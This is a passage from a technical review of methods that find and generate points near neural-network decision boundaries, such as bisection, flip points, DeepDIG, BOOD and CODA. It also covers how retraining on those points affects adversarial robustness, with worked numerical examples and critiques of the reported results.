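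If the attack changes the prediction, the boundary is within ε of the input. The boundary may still be that close if the prediction stays the same, because the attack may have failed to find it. The result is only a yes or no, but some adversarial training methods roughly estimate the distance by counting the PGD steps taken before the prediction changes.

The budget is hard to choose because distances to the boundary vary so much between images. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, give two examples with a Euclidean budget of 0.5. In the first, the boundary was 0.178 from the image, but the adversarial example produced by the attack was 0.494 away. This kind of attack minimizes the loss for the wrong label, and that loss usually keeps falling beyond the boundary, so the attack tends to use its whole budget. The second image was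 2.14 from the closest boundary point they found, so an attack with the same budget would find no adversarial example.

Gradient attacks can also fail when the gradient vanishes. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* found this problem away from the training data in networks trained for too long. The paper used FGSM to estimate how much of the input space lies near the boundary, sampling points from the whole input space, around the training data, and around the boundary between training classes. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate, so it can work with tiny gradients, but many of these were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, leaving FGSM without a direction. The paper recommends a different attack for points far from the training data.

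This can happen with the usual loss because its gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the label. At point A, p is 0.88 and the factor is 0.12. If training multiplied the score by ten, the boundary would not move, but the factor would fall to about two billionths. DeepFool avoids this problem because it uses the gradients of the scores, which would grow tenfold. It could still fail if the scores became flat.

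### Crossing the boundary and bisecting

Bisection can find a boundary point between two points on opposite sides of the boundary, using only predicted classes. It tests the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different classes, and repeats. Ten tests shorten the interval by a factor of 1,024.

The midpoint of A and B is (1.5, 1.35), which scores −0.1, so it is on B's side. The next interval runs from A to this midpoint, and further halving leads to about (1.52, 1.36). This point is on the boundary but 0.50 from A, whereas the boundary point nearest to A is 0.40 away. Bisection finds where the line between the two starting points crosses the boundary, so its result depends on which pair is used.

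Researchers choose the pair in several ways. *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (2025) samples pairs of correctly classified inputs from opposite classes and bisects between them until it has enough boundary points. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* bisects between each input and its PGD example, because PGD may land far beyond the boundary it crosses. For A, the PGD example with a maximum-norm budget of 0.3 is (1.7, 1.2). Bisecting between A and that example gives (1.71, 1.21), A's nearest boundary point in the maximum norm.

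*Boundary on the Table* (2025) applies bisection to tabular data when only predicted labels are available. The method makes random changes to an input and increases their size until the label changes. It then bisects between the last point with the original label and the first with a new one until the two are closer than a set tolerance, and returns the point with the new label.

A line can also cross the boundary more than once, and bisection finds only one crossing, which may not be the first. In the ship and aeroplane classifier that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary studied, most lines between images were simple, but some crossed the boundary several times, more often between test images than training images. Among pairs of correctly classified ships in the test set, 11% of the connecting lines left the ship region and came back. Bisection cannot start on such a pair because both ends have the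 same class. Testing points at regular intervals finds these crossings if the intervals are small enough, but takes many more predictions.

Even a successful bisection stops at a point slightly to one side of the boundary. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), which uses only the classifier's labels, estimates the direction of the boundary by making small random changes to that point and recording which ones change the label. If the point is too far from the boundary, small changes may all give the same label, while larger ones make the estimate less accurate. The attack therefore bisects to a stricter tolerance for inputs with more dimensions.

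Other methods start with bisection, then look for a boundary point closer to the original input. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) bisects at most ten times, then uses gradients to move along the boundary towards the original input. *GeoDA* (2020), which needs only the classifier's predicted labels, estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary and searches along it from the original input for a new crossing. If the boundary were flat and the estimate perfect, one round would find the boundary point nearest the original input in Euclidean distance. The boundaries of deep networks curve slightly, so *GeoDA* repeats the process from each new boundary point.

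### Solving for the closest flip point

To find the boundary point, or flip point, closest to an input x, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary solve

$$\min_{\hat x} \|\hat x - x\| \quad \text{such that } z_i(\hat x) = z_j(\hat x) \text{ and } z_i(\hat x) > z_k(\hat x) \text{ for every other class } k$$

The equality puts the point on the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$, and the inequalities ensure that no other class scores higher. With ten classes, each input has nine such problems, one for each class other than the predicted one. Further constraints can keep pixel values within their permitted range or ensure that a person in a census table has exactly one marital status.

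Standard optimization software can solve these problems, but it needs a usable gradient. Each unit in Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's networks applies an S-shaped function that is almost flat at both ends, so gradients can vanish inside the network too. When the direct search fails, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary alter the network so that x itself is a flip point and the gradients are neither too large nor too small. They then restore the original network in up to ten stages, starting each search from the flip point found at the previous stage.

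On a 2017 MacBook, finding a closest flip point took less than a second for MNIST, two classes of CIFAR-10 and the breast cancer data. It took about five seconds for Adult Income, a census dataset with both numerical and categorical features. The classifiers were fully connected networks with 30 to 2,304 input features, so these times are weak evidence of how long the search would take on large modern classifiers.

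The problem is non-convex, so the solver may stop at a point that is the closest only in its neighbourhood. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary compared three optimization packages and their own staged method, and almost always got the same point. For fewer than 5% of images, one type of algorithm found a closer point. This agreement suggests that the solvers usually find the closest point overall, but doesn't prove it, because searches that start from the same input can all end at the same local solution.

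The search can be constrained so that only chosen features may change. If only x may change, the closest flip point to A is (1.33, 1.5), at a distance of 0.67. If only y may change, it is (2, 1), at a distance of 0.50. When only one feature may change, the search runs along a line, so bisection is enough.

*Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2020) later applied this to a network that used 20 features to rate credit risk. For one person rated a bad risk, changing any single feature could not change the prediction, but changing both features in a pair could for 29 of the 190 possible pairs. Each search took a few milliseconds. When all the features could change, the closest flip point differed from the person's original data in five of them. For example, the share of available credit in use fell from 33% to 19.4%. When counts such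 as the number of accounts had to be whole numbers, that share fell to 8.5% instead.

A constrained flip point can lie on the boundary and still be unrealistic. In a second dataset, a network predicted that a credit card customer with a bill of $3,913 would default. When the search could change only the current bill, the prediction flipped at −$2,310,000. The network had apparently not learned that a customer with nothing to pay cannot default. Correlated features cause a similar problem. For example, changing a person's income while fixing their net worth may produce someone who is unlikely to exist.

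### How far linear estimates miss

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also used flip points to test linear approximations. Their classifier separated ships from aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, using 200 wavelet coefficients per image, and had a test accuracy of 84.05%. For images less than 0.01 from the boundary, the first-order estimate was about half the distance to the closest flip point. For images farther away, the estimate was sometimes too small by a factor of 20 or more.

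The direction of the first-order estimate was much more useful than its length. Searching along that direction found boundary crossings that were, on average, 1.06 times as far from the input as the closest flip point. For 7% of the data, however, the line left the range of valid images before crossing the boundary. Keeping the estimate's direction and searching along it for the crossing therefore improves the estimate with little extra computation.

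Yousefzadeh and O'Leary are more critical of the direction, because its angle to the shortest path grew with distance. If the boundary were flat, an angle of 19 degrees would make the path 6% longer. They conclude that the boundary is highly curved, even locally. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues treat it as flat because its mean curvature is small around images in modern networks. These views are compatible, because bends in opposite directions can cancel in the mean, and Paiton and colleagues found such bends at every boundary point they examined. The factor of 20 also comes from one small network with S-shaped units, so it may not apply to the ReLU networks common in image classification.

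In the table below, exactness covers both whether the point is on the boundary and whether it is the closest one.

| Method | Access needed | Cost per input | Exactness | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin or confidence | Scores | One forward pass | Ranking only, with no boundary point | Ignores how quickly the scores change |
| First-order estimate | Scores and gradients | One forward pass and a gradient per class | Exact only for linear scores | Can be far too short or too long |
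| DeepFool | Scores and gradients | Usually fewer than three steps, each with a gradient per class | Just past the boundary, often not the closest point | Path bends away from the shortest route |
| DeepFool with correction | Scores and gradients | About twice as many gradients as DeepFool | Closer than DeepFool, with no guarantee | May stop at a local solution |
| Small-budget attack | Gradients of the loss | One gradient per step | Shows only that the boundary is within the budget | Vanishing gradients, or a badly chosen budget |
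| Bisection | Predicted labels and a point on each side | About 10 to 20 predictions | On the boundary within tolerance, rarely the closest point | Depends on the starting pair and can miss other crossings |
| Closest flip point | Scores and gradients | Under one second to five seconds in small networks | On the boundary within tolerance, usually the closest point found | May stop at a local solution |
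| Flip point with one free feature | Scores or predicted labels | A few milliseconds in a small network | Closest point along that feature if there is only one crossing | May not exist or may make no practical sense |

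## How are a few boundary points extended into many?

Bisection, DeepFool and flip-point searches return one boundary point per starting input or pair of inputs. The boundary has only one dimension fewer than the input space (3,071 for CIFAR-10 images), so even thousands of these points leave most of it unsampled. Several methods generate additional points. A generated point is useful for retraining if it lies near the boundary and resembles inputs the classifier will receive in use, but the studies that propose these methods rarely measure both.

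### Why real inputs leave gaps

Boundary points can be scarce because one class is rare. Nguyen, Cooper and Kamei (2009), in *Borderline Over-sampling for Imbalanced Data Classification*, explain that few examples of a rare class fall near the ideal boundary, while many examples of the common class do. A support vector machine then places its boundary too close to the rare class. Suppose the ideal boundary is at 0 on a line, the nearest common-class example is at −0.1, and the nearest rare-class example is at 2. The margin is widest with the boundary at 0.95, so the machine will misclassify every rare-class input between 0 and 0.95.

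Adversarial training also creates a shortage of images near the boundary, because it pushes the boundary away from them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Interpolation for Adversarial Training*, call a training image attackable if PGD makes the network misclassify it. On CIFAR-10, the share of attackable images dropped quickly after epoch 30, just as robust accuracy on test images stopped rising and began to fall. Chen and colleagues conclude that the network was running out of useful examples. The timing is weak evidence for this, because they also cut the learning rate at epoch 30, and a network that had begun to memorize its training images would show the same pattern.

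Ordinary image networks have many near-boundary images. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary is close to each image in dozens of directions, but a search for the nearest boundary point samples only one of them.

### Interpolating and extrapolating from support vectors

The simplest way to make new points is to combine old ones. SMOTE, a popular method for imbalanced data, places new rare-class points at random on the lines between each rare-class example and its nearest neighbours of the same class. Borderline over-sampling, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, works only from examples near the boundary and sometimes places the new points beyond them:

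1. Train a support vector machine on the original data and take the support vectors that belong to the rare class.
2. Divide the desired number of new points evenly among these support vectors.
3. For each support vector s, find its nearest neighbours in the whole training set.
4. If fewer than half of them belong to the common class, extrapolate: pick a rare-class neighbour n and a random number ρ between 0 and 1, and add the point s + ρ(s − n).
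5. Otherwise, interpolate as SMOTE does, by adding s + ρ(n − s).
6. Give every new point the rare class's label and retrain on the enlarged data.

The two formulas have different effects. Take the boundary 3x + 4y = 10 again, and let A = (2, 1.5) be a support vector of the rare class with (3, 2) as its neighbour. With ρ = 0.5, interpolation gives (2.5, 1.75), which is 0.90 from the line, more than twice as far as A. Extrapolation gives (1.5, 1.25), which is 0.10 from the line on the other side. To fit that point's label, the retrained classifier has to move its boundary past the point. Nothing confirms that the label is right, and the neighbour count in step 4 is the only safeguard against a wrong one.

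Nguyen and colleagues tried the method on six small public datasets in which the common class was 4 to 61 times as large as the rare one. They scored each classifier by the square root of the product of its accuracies on the two classes, so a classifier that never predicts the rare class scores zero. The average score was 59.3% for a plain support vector machine, 70.8% with SMOTE, 71.3% with SMOTE restricted to support vectors, and 77.0% with borderline over-sampling.

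Concentrating on the boundary therefore gained only half a point over ordinary SMOTE, and the rest of the improvement came with extrapolation. Most of that remainder came from one dataset of spoken vowels, where borderline over-sampling scored 84.3% and restricted SMOTE scored 56.5%. Without that dataset, their averages are 75.6% and 74.3%. The vowel classes are well separated, which left plenty of empty space to extrapolate into. None of the rare-class examples had a common-class example among its five nearest neighbours.

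Nguyen and colleagues did not measure how far their new points lay from the boundary, and they tested accuracy on ordinary data, without attacks. Their method is best seen as a precursor to the later ones.

### DeepDIG: searching between two classes

A point between two rows of a table is often a plausible row, but the average of two photographs looks like a double exposure. Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019), in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, wanted points that lie on the boundary and still look like real images. Their method, DeepDIG, works on one pair of classes at a time, a source class s and a target class t.

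It begins with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. This one learns to rebuild images of class s so that the classifier assigns them to t. For an image x, it minimizes

$$\|x - A_1(x)\|_2^2 + \alpha \, \mathrm{CE}(f(A_1(x)), t)$$

where $A_1(x)$ is the rebuilt image, f gives the classifier's probabilities, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the classifier is confident that the image belongs to t. The first term keeps the rebuilt image similar to the original, and the second pushes it across the boundary. Karimi and colleagues set α, the balance between the terms, to 0.8.

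A second autoencoder takes these rebuilt images and learns, with the same kind of loss, to turn them back into images that the classifier assigns to s. DeepDIG now has two similar images on opposite sides of the boundary. It bisects between them until the probabilities of s and t differ by less than 0.0001, or stops without a result if a midpoint lands in a third class. Karimi and colleagues then swap s and t and repeat the process to approach the boundary from both sides.

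Meeting this stopping rule is good evidence that a point is on the boundary. If the two classes share nearly all the probability, a difference of 0.0001 between their probabilities means a gap of about 0.0002 between their logits. In the example above, where the score has a slope of 5, that gap would put a point about 0.00004 from the line.

Karimi and colleagues compared DeepDIG with two baselines that used bisection between real training images. The first paired images from the two classes at random, and the second paired each image with the closest one across the boundary, measured in the features of the network's last hidden layer. They tested two networks per dataset. The table gives the percentage of searches that reached the boundary.

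| Dataset | Classes | DeepDIG | Random pairs | Closest pairs |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 1 and 2 | 98.7–99.2 | 48.5–79.3 | 22.5–86.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Trousers and pullovers | 93.2–98.9 | 16.0–30.6 | 8.4–33.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cars and birds | 70.6–73.7 | 12.1–14.0 | 13.6–38.5 |

The baselines failed because a third class lay between the two images. The ship and aeroplane classifier that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary studied had only two classes, so it could not fail this way. DeepDIG's starting images are much closer together, which leaves less room for a third class, but more than a quarter of its searches still failed on CIFAR-10.

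Karimi and colleagues judged realism by eye. DeepDIG's images of digits and clothes looked real, whereas bisection between real images produced blends in which both a pullover and trousers were visible. The CIFAR-10 images from the two autoencoders had lost their colours, but the cars and birds were still recognizable.

Comparing the networks' features gives a less favourable result. For each network, Karimi and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine to separate real images of the two classes by their features. It classified more than 99% of real test images correctly, but only 37% to 83% of the boundary points. In plots of the features, the boundary points occupied a different region from the real images. Some separation is unavoidable because points where two classes tie must lie between them. Still, a network retrained on such points might improve mostly in a region where real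 images seldom fall.

Karimi and colleagues did not test whether that would happen. They used the points to measure how complicated the boundary was, and did not retrain a classifier or report attacks on one. Retraining with DeepDIG would also take a lot of preparation. In a ten-class problem, each image yields at most nine boundary points, one per target class, and covering every ordered pair of classes would take 180 autoencoders.

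### A generator that aims for the boundary

A generative model can produce any number of images because it starts from random noise. *Enhancing the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Boundary Conditional GAN* (Sun, Zhu and Lin, 2019) uses a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains a generator to make images and a discriminator to tell them from real ones. In a conditional GAN, the generator also receives a class label and has to make an image of that class.

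Sun and colleagues add a penalty to the generator's usual loss $L_G$, which gives

$$L_G + \beta \, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, P(y|x))\right]$$

Here P(y|x) is the set of probabilities that the classifier under repair gives to a generated image x, U is the uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. With K classes and probabilities $p_k$, it equals

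$$\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, P) = -\ln K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \ln p_k$$

The penalty is zero only when every class has the same probability. For two classes, it works as Sun and colleagues intend. It is zero on the boundary, 0.43 at point A, and 4.3 at a point that scores 10.

With ten classes, a low penalty doesn't reliably mean that an image is near the boundary. If the classifier gives an image a 49.9% chance of being a cat, a 49.9% chance of being a dog, and 0.025% for each of the other eight classes, the image is on the boundary, but its penalty is 4.5. An image with a 99.1% chance of being a cat and 0.1% for each other class is far from a tie, but its penalty is lower, at 3.9. The penalty is lowest when all ten classes are equally likely, whereas most of the boundary consists of ties between two classes. Sun and colleagues' evidence that the penalty draws samples to the boundary comes from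 a two-class problem in the plane, where this difficulty doesn't arise.

The usual GAN loss is meant to keep the generated images realistic. Sun and colleagues observed that more diverse images made the classifier more robust, but that images of the wrong class lowered its clean accuracy. To limit the drop in accuracy, they mixed real images with the generated ones when they retrained the classifier.

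They then attacked the retrained classifier with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent.

| Training | Clean | PGD | CW |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 81.7 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 76.2 | 38.9 | 34.4 |
| Defensive distillation | 84.9 | 75.1 | 0.0 |
| Boundary Conditional GAN | 80.9 | 80.2 | 80.7 |

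On these figures, PGD lowers the retrained classifier's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, which is suspiciously little. The CW attack, as Sun and colleagues describe it, penalizes large changes but doesn't limit them, and a large enough change can turn any picture into one of another class. A classifier that keeps its full accuracy under CW has therefore probably made the attack's search fail. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was higher under CW than on clean images (85.9% against 85.4%), although the CW test used only 1,000 images.

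The row for defensive distillation shows how misleading PGD can be. This older defence trains a network on the softened probabilities of another. The distilled network kept 75.1% accuracy under PGD but lost all of it under CW. Sun and colleagues also estimated the average smallest change that fooled each CIFAR-10 network. The estimates were 2.00 for their network, 0.41 for adversarial training and 1.84 for the distilled network, so this measure also failed to reveal the distilled network's weakness. Gradients too small for the attacks to follow would explain these results even if the boundary had not moved.

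The paper predates AutoAttack, which appeared in 2020 and includes an attack that needs no gradients. Sun and colleagues also don't state a budget for PGD, so their 80.2% is hard to compare with later figures. It should not count as evidence that boundary samples work better than adversarial training until a test with AutoAttack confirms it.

### BOOD: boundary images for detecting unfamiliar inputs

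Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, use generated images to train an out-of-distribution detector. This is a model that flags inputs belonging to none of the known classes, such as a photograph of a brick wall shown to a classifier of animals. Examples of everything that a classifier might wrongly meet are expensive to collect, so Liao and colleagues make them from images near the boundaries between known classes:

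1. Train an image encoder whose features are compatible with the ones that Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, receives for the names of the classes.
2. Starting from the features of each training image, take small steps that raise the classifier's loss, and count the steps until the predicted class changes. Keep the 5% of images that need the fewest.
3. Move the features of these images across the boundary and two steps further.
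4. Use Stable Diffusion to turn the moved features into images, 1,000 for each class.
5. Train the detector to separate these images from the real ones.

Each step changes every feature by at most 0.015, so an image that needs ten steps to cross the boundary is at most 0.15 from it in feature space, measured by the maximum norm. This is direct evidence that the selected features are near the boundary, but the final images may not be, because Stable Diffusion still has to generate them. Liao and colleagues also warn that the classifier can be wrong about features unlike those in its training data, including about when they have crossed the boundary.

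The images don't need to look like members of a known class, since the detector should reject them. Liao and colleagues found that with more steps beyond the boundary, the images gradually came to resemble another class or no class at all. Two extra steps worked best. More steps may move the features into another class's region, and the detector would then learn to reject ordinary members of that class.

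On CIFAR-100, Liao and colleagues set the detector to accept 95% of familiar images and measured the percentage of unfamiliar images it also accepted. This averaged 10.7% over five test datasets, compared with 40.3% for DreamOOD, the best earlier method. DreamOOD samples features from sparsely populated regions without locating the boundary. The improvement was much smaller on ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, where the rate fell from 38.8% to 35.4%.

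Liao and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time on CIFAR-100 and found that both the choice of features and the move matter. When they moved randomly chosen features across the boundary, the detector accepted 44.3% of unfamiliar images, slightly worse than DreamOOD. When they picked the features nearest the boundary but didn't move them, it accepted 99.6%, presumably because it had learned to reject ordinary images. Finding and moving the near-boundary features took only about 0.1 of the 16.7 hours, and generating images and training the detector took nearly all the rest.

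Among these generative methods, BOOD provides the best evidence that starting near the boundary makes a difference, but that evidence concerns unfamiliar images. Liao and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks, and their classifier was slightly less accurate on CIFAR-100 than DreamOOD's (78.0% versus 78.9%).

### CODA: new points in every epoch

Points generated before retraining go out of date as the boundary moves. Chen and colleagues avoid this by generating new points in each epoch of adversarial training. They called the method guided interpolation in 2021. *Decision Boundary-aware Data Augmentation for Adversarial Training* (2022), a journal article with nearly the same abstract and several of the same authors, calls it CODA.

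Adversarial training already attacks every training image, so listing the attackable ones requires no extra computation. In the next epoch, the 2021 version averages random pairs of images from this list pixel by pixel, along with their labels. Each batch is half averaged images and half real ones. The method then attacks the whole batch and trains on the results. The batches are no larger than in ordinary adversarial training, so the comparison between the two is fair.

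A related method, mixup, combines random pairs of images in random proportions. Chen and colleagues argue that this is wrong for adversarial training because it teaches the network to change its confidence gradually between classes, whereas a robust network should keep the same prediction throughout each image's neighbourhood and change it abruptly in between. They therefore mix the two images equally, which gave higher robust accuracy than random proportions or any other fixed proportions they tried.

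The average of two points on opposite sides of a boundary can be very close to it. The midpoint of A and B, for example, is only 0.02 from the line. In a deep network, the average isn't guaranteed to be close to the boundary. As evidence that their averaged images were, Chen and colleagues report that nearly 90% were attackable, a much higher share than with mixup.

That 90% depends on a special definition of "attackable", however. An average of a cat and a dog counts only if the network predicts neither cat nor dog after the attack. This shows that a third class was within reach or that the network already classified the image as something else, but not that the image was near the boundary between cats and dogs. With only two classes, an average of both could never qualify, even if it were exactly on the boundary. The averages are also double exposures of the kind that DeepDIG was designed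 to avoid, and Chen and colleagues do not claim that they look real.

Unlike Sun and colleagues, they tested with AutoAttack. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 for each network's best version during training and its final version. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that separately penalizes changes in the prediction.

| Network | Training | PGD, best | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final |
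|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 51.05 | 47.25 | 43.28 |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial with averages | 53.57 | 47.91 | 45.59 |
| WideResNet-32-10 | Adversarial | 53.66 | 50.96 | 45.82 |
| WideResNet-32-10 | Adversarial with averages | 55.92 | 51.92 | 46.70 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 55.33 | 52.54 | 50.09 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES with averages | 57.45 | 53.37 | 53.08 |

The best versions of the networks improve by 2.1 to 2.5 points under PGD but only 0.7 to 1.0 under AutoAttack, a stronger test. On ResNet-18, the AutoAttack gain is 66 images out of 10,000. The final networks gained more in two of the three cases, which suggests that the method mainly helps limit the decline late in training. However, on WideResNet-32-10, an existing method that smooths training and adds no boundary points had a final accuracy of 48.07% under AutoAttack, compared with 46.70% with averages.

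The method lowered the best accuracy under AutoAttack from 43.70% to 41.91% when used with a fast version of adversarial training that attacks each image in a single step. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, accuracy at a budget of 4/255 rose from 74.52% to 77.98% under PGD, but only from 74.86% to 75.10% under CW.

Chen and colleagues' results also show why older figures need checking. They trained a WideResNet-32-10 with a mixup-based defence from 2019, and it scored 50.85% under PGD but 11.51% under AutoAttack.

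*Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning* (2023) adapts the idea to networks that learn from a series of datasets and tend to forget the earlier ones. It mixes images from both the old and new data that the network misclassified in the previous iteration. The old images are meant to preserve the existing boundary while the network learns a new one.

A wider comparison of augmentation methods suggests that the rest of the training setup also matters. In *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024) tested five methods. They found that the newer ones, which had been proposed to improve robustness, did so only when combined with classical steps such as flipping and rotating images, and reduced it when used alone. Tests of boundary samples should therefore use the same classical steps with and without those samples.

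### Monte Carlo sampling

Another approach samples the boundary at random, without deriving its shape from the network's equations. *Adversarial Training of Neural Networks with Decision Boundary Sampling* (2026) uses Monte Carlo sampling, which estimates a property of a complicated system from many random draws. It then uses several strategies to generate adversarial examples close to the boundary and adds them to the training data. The stated reason is that conventional adversarial training works poorly on unevenly distributed samples.

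The study concludes that singularity is one potential source of vulnerability. A singularity is a place where a surface is not smooth, such as a corner. The creases in the boundaries of ReLU networks would be examples. The study also claims a real improvement in robustness, but its abstract gives no dataset, attack or accuracy, so there is little evidence that the idea works.

### Sentences near the boundary

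Sentences consist of separate words, so nobody can average two of them as they would two images. Jin, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Effectiveness and Robustness in a Low-Resource Regime via Decision-Boundary-aware Data Augmentation*, get around this by moving a sentence's numerical representation. An encoder turns the sentence into a representation z, a classifier predicts the class from z, and a decoder learns to rebuild the sentence. To make a new sentence, Jin and colleagues repeat the step

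$$z \leftarrow z - \lambda \nabla_z L(C(z), \bar y)$$

where C(z) is the classifier's prediction, λ is the step size, and the target ȳ gives every class the same probability. The decoder then writes a sentence from the new z. Finally, the classifier scores that sentence, and its probabilities become the sentence's label.

With two classes, the loss used here is lowest at the boundary, unlike the loss in an ordinary attack, so small enough steps will settle there. With more classes, it differs from Sun and colleagues' penalty only by a constant and shares its flaw of favouring a tie among all the classes. This flaw applies to one of the datasets that Jin and colleagues used, which has six classes.

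The decoder also needs encouragement to write something new, because it tends to reproduce the original sentence. Jin and colleagues' solution is to look at the few most likely next words. If these account for only a small share of the probability, the choice probably matters little to the meaning, so the decoder must pick a less likely word. If they dominate, it may use them. (The pseudocode in the paper has this rule the wrong way round.)

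The resulting sentences are closer to the boundary than the originals, but not on it. In two of the three examples that Jin and colleagues print, the classifier's confidence that a film review is positive falls from 100% to about 75%, which still leaves a logit gap of about 1.1. As with BOOD, the representation may reach the boundary even though the output generated from it does not.

The examples are only partly convincing as English. In one review, "you are in for a treat!" becomes "you are in for hatred!", and the generated version of another contains invented names and a sentence that makes no sense. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the language may be incorrect and that the generated sentences may be distributed differently from real ones.

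Even so, the new sentences helped when training data were scarce. With 1% of SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, they raised the accuracy of BERT, a standard language model, from 82.0% to 88.9%. With 1% of IMDb, a set of full-length reviews, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 84.6%. But a method that had GPT-3 write mixed examples reached 87.7% on SST-2 and 86.2% on IMDb, so much of the benefit may come from more varied text. Gradually moving the sentences closer to the boundary during training made little difference on three datasets and lowered accuracy on IMDb from 84.6% to 80.6%.

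AutoAttack makes small changes to continuous values, so it does not apply to words. Jin and colleagues instead tested a tenth of the test data with two attacks that replace words until the prediction changes. Under one attack, TextFooler, a classifier that separates subjective from objective sentences was 36% accurate with their method, compared with 22% when trained on randomly edited sentences and 8% with the GPT-3 examples. They give no figure for a classifier trained without added sentences, so how much their method improves on ordinary training is unknown. On IMDb, where the attack has many more words to choose from, accuracy was 6% with their method and 0% and 2% with the others.

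## What label should a boundary point get, and how does it move the boundary?

Retraining on a generated boundary point requires a label, and the label determines which way the boundary moves. Giving the point the class of the input it came from moves the boundary away from that input, giving it the rival class moves the boundary towards the input, and splitting the label equally between the two classes leaves the boundary where it is. Researchers have tried all three options, and some have created new classes for such points.

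### One training step by hand

Logistic regression is simple enough to show the effect exactly. It turns a score s into the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) that an input belongs to the positive class. With a learning rate of 1, one gradient step on a point u with label t (1 for the positive class, 0 for the negative class) is

$$w \leftarrow w + (t - p)\,u, \qquad b \leftarrow b + (t - p)$$

where w holds the weights and b is the constant term. If there are several points, their changes add up. Every boundary point has p = 0.5, so a label of 1 adds half the point's coordinates to the weights and 0.5 to the constant, and a label of 0 subtracts the same amounts.

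In the earlier example, the boundary is 3x + 4y = 10, with A = (2, 1.5) in the positive class and B = (1, 1.2) in the negative class. A's nearest boundary point is (1.76, 1.18). Giving that point A's label changes the weights from (3, 4) to (3.88, 4.59) and the constant from −10 to −9.5. A's score rises from 2 to 5.145 and the length of the weights from 5 to 6.01, so A is now 0.86 from the boundary. But B's score is now −0.11, so B is only 0.02 from the boundary.

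The table gives the distances after one step for several choices of label. Each step uses only the losses of the added points, to isolate their effect.

| Boundary points added | Label | Distance of A | Distance of B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| A's | A's class | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| A's | B's class | 0.29, on the wrong side | 1.07 |
| A's | Half each | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| A's and B's | Each input's own class | 0.44 | 0.43 |

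Adding only A's boundary point slides the line away from A and towards B. Adding both points makes the changes to the constant cancel, so the line turns slightly instead of sliding, and the smaller of the two distances rises from 0.40 to 0.43.

That gain doesn't hold if the step also includes the losses of A and B. The distances are then 0.51 for A and 0.38 for B, so the smaller distance falls. Most of the drop in B's distance comes from the original points, because the same step without any boundary points gives 0.46 and 0.38. When A's boundary point is the only one added, including the original losses moves the line past B, which ends up 0.02 on the wrong side.

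Training to the end can also give a different result from a single step. A support vector machine trained on A, B and both boundary points would choose the line 4x − 3y = 1.95, which is at right angles to the original boundary and only 0.31 from each of the four points. If it were trained on A and B alone, its boundary would be 0.52 from each of them. The two boundary points have different labels and are only 0.62 apart, so the line has to pass between them. A neural network's boundary can bend, so it doesn't have to turn like this, but nearby boundary points with different labels still limit the margin's width.

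A label of one half produces no gradient at the boundary because t − p is zero. If the boundary moves, the label produces a gradient that pulls it back. Suppose A's boundary point first gets A's label, which moves the distances to 0.86 and 0.02, and then gets a label of one half. The next step brings the distances to 0.46 and 0.38, most of the way back to where they started.

### Keeping the original label

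Yousefzadeh and O'Leary give each flip point the correct label of the input it came from. Retraining then tends to push the boundary away from inputs the classifier got right and correct the error on those it got wrong. In the worked example, the point (1.5, 1.2) belongs to the positive class but lies 0.14 on the wrong side of the line. One training step on its nearest boundary point, labelled positive, moves the line so that (1.5, 1.2) lies 0.30 on the right side.

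Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tried this on MNIST by adding one flip point for each training digit that their network misclassified. The retrained network learned every example in the enlarged training set, and its accuracy on test digits rose from 98.2% to 98.6%, or about 40 more digits out of 10,000. This is weak evidence for flip points in particular, because they did not compare flip points with second copies of the misclassified digits, which would also give the mistakes more weight.

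Training on flip points can also change how much a classifier relies on a particular feature. In the Adult Income data, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found that people from Mexico were the most likely to have a flip point with a different country of origin. For the people from Mexico whose flip points had a different country, they searched again with the country fixed and added the new flip points to the training data, giving each one the label of the person it came from. Before retraining, Mexico had a large weight in the first principal component (the main pattern) of the changes that produced the flip points. After retraining, it did not appear in the first ten components, and accuracy had risen by 0.05%.

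This result is uncertain because they calculated the components from the directions to "the new flip points" without stating whether the country could change in that search. If the country was fixed, Mexico could not have appeared in any component, whatever the network had learned.

### The credit-default experiment

A later experiment by Yousefzadeh and O'Leary is a better test because they deliberately created a bias and then tried to remove it. The task was to predict which of 30,000 credit card customers would default on their next payment. A network trained on the ordinary training data was 81.8% accurate, and age influenced its predictions less than any other feature.

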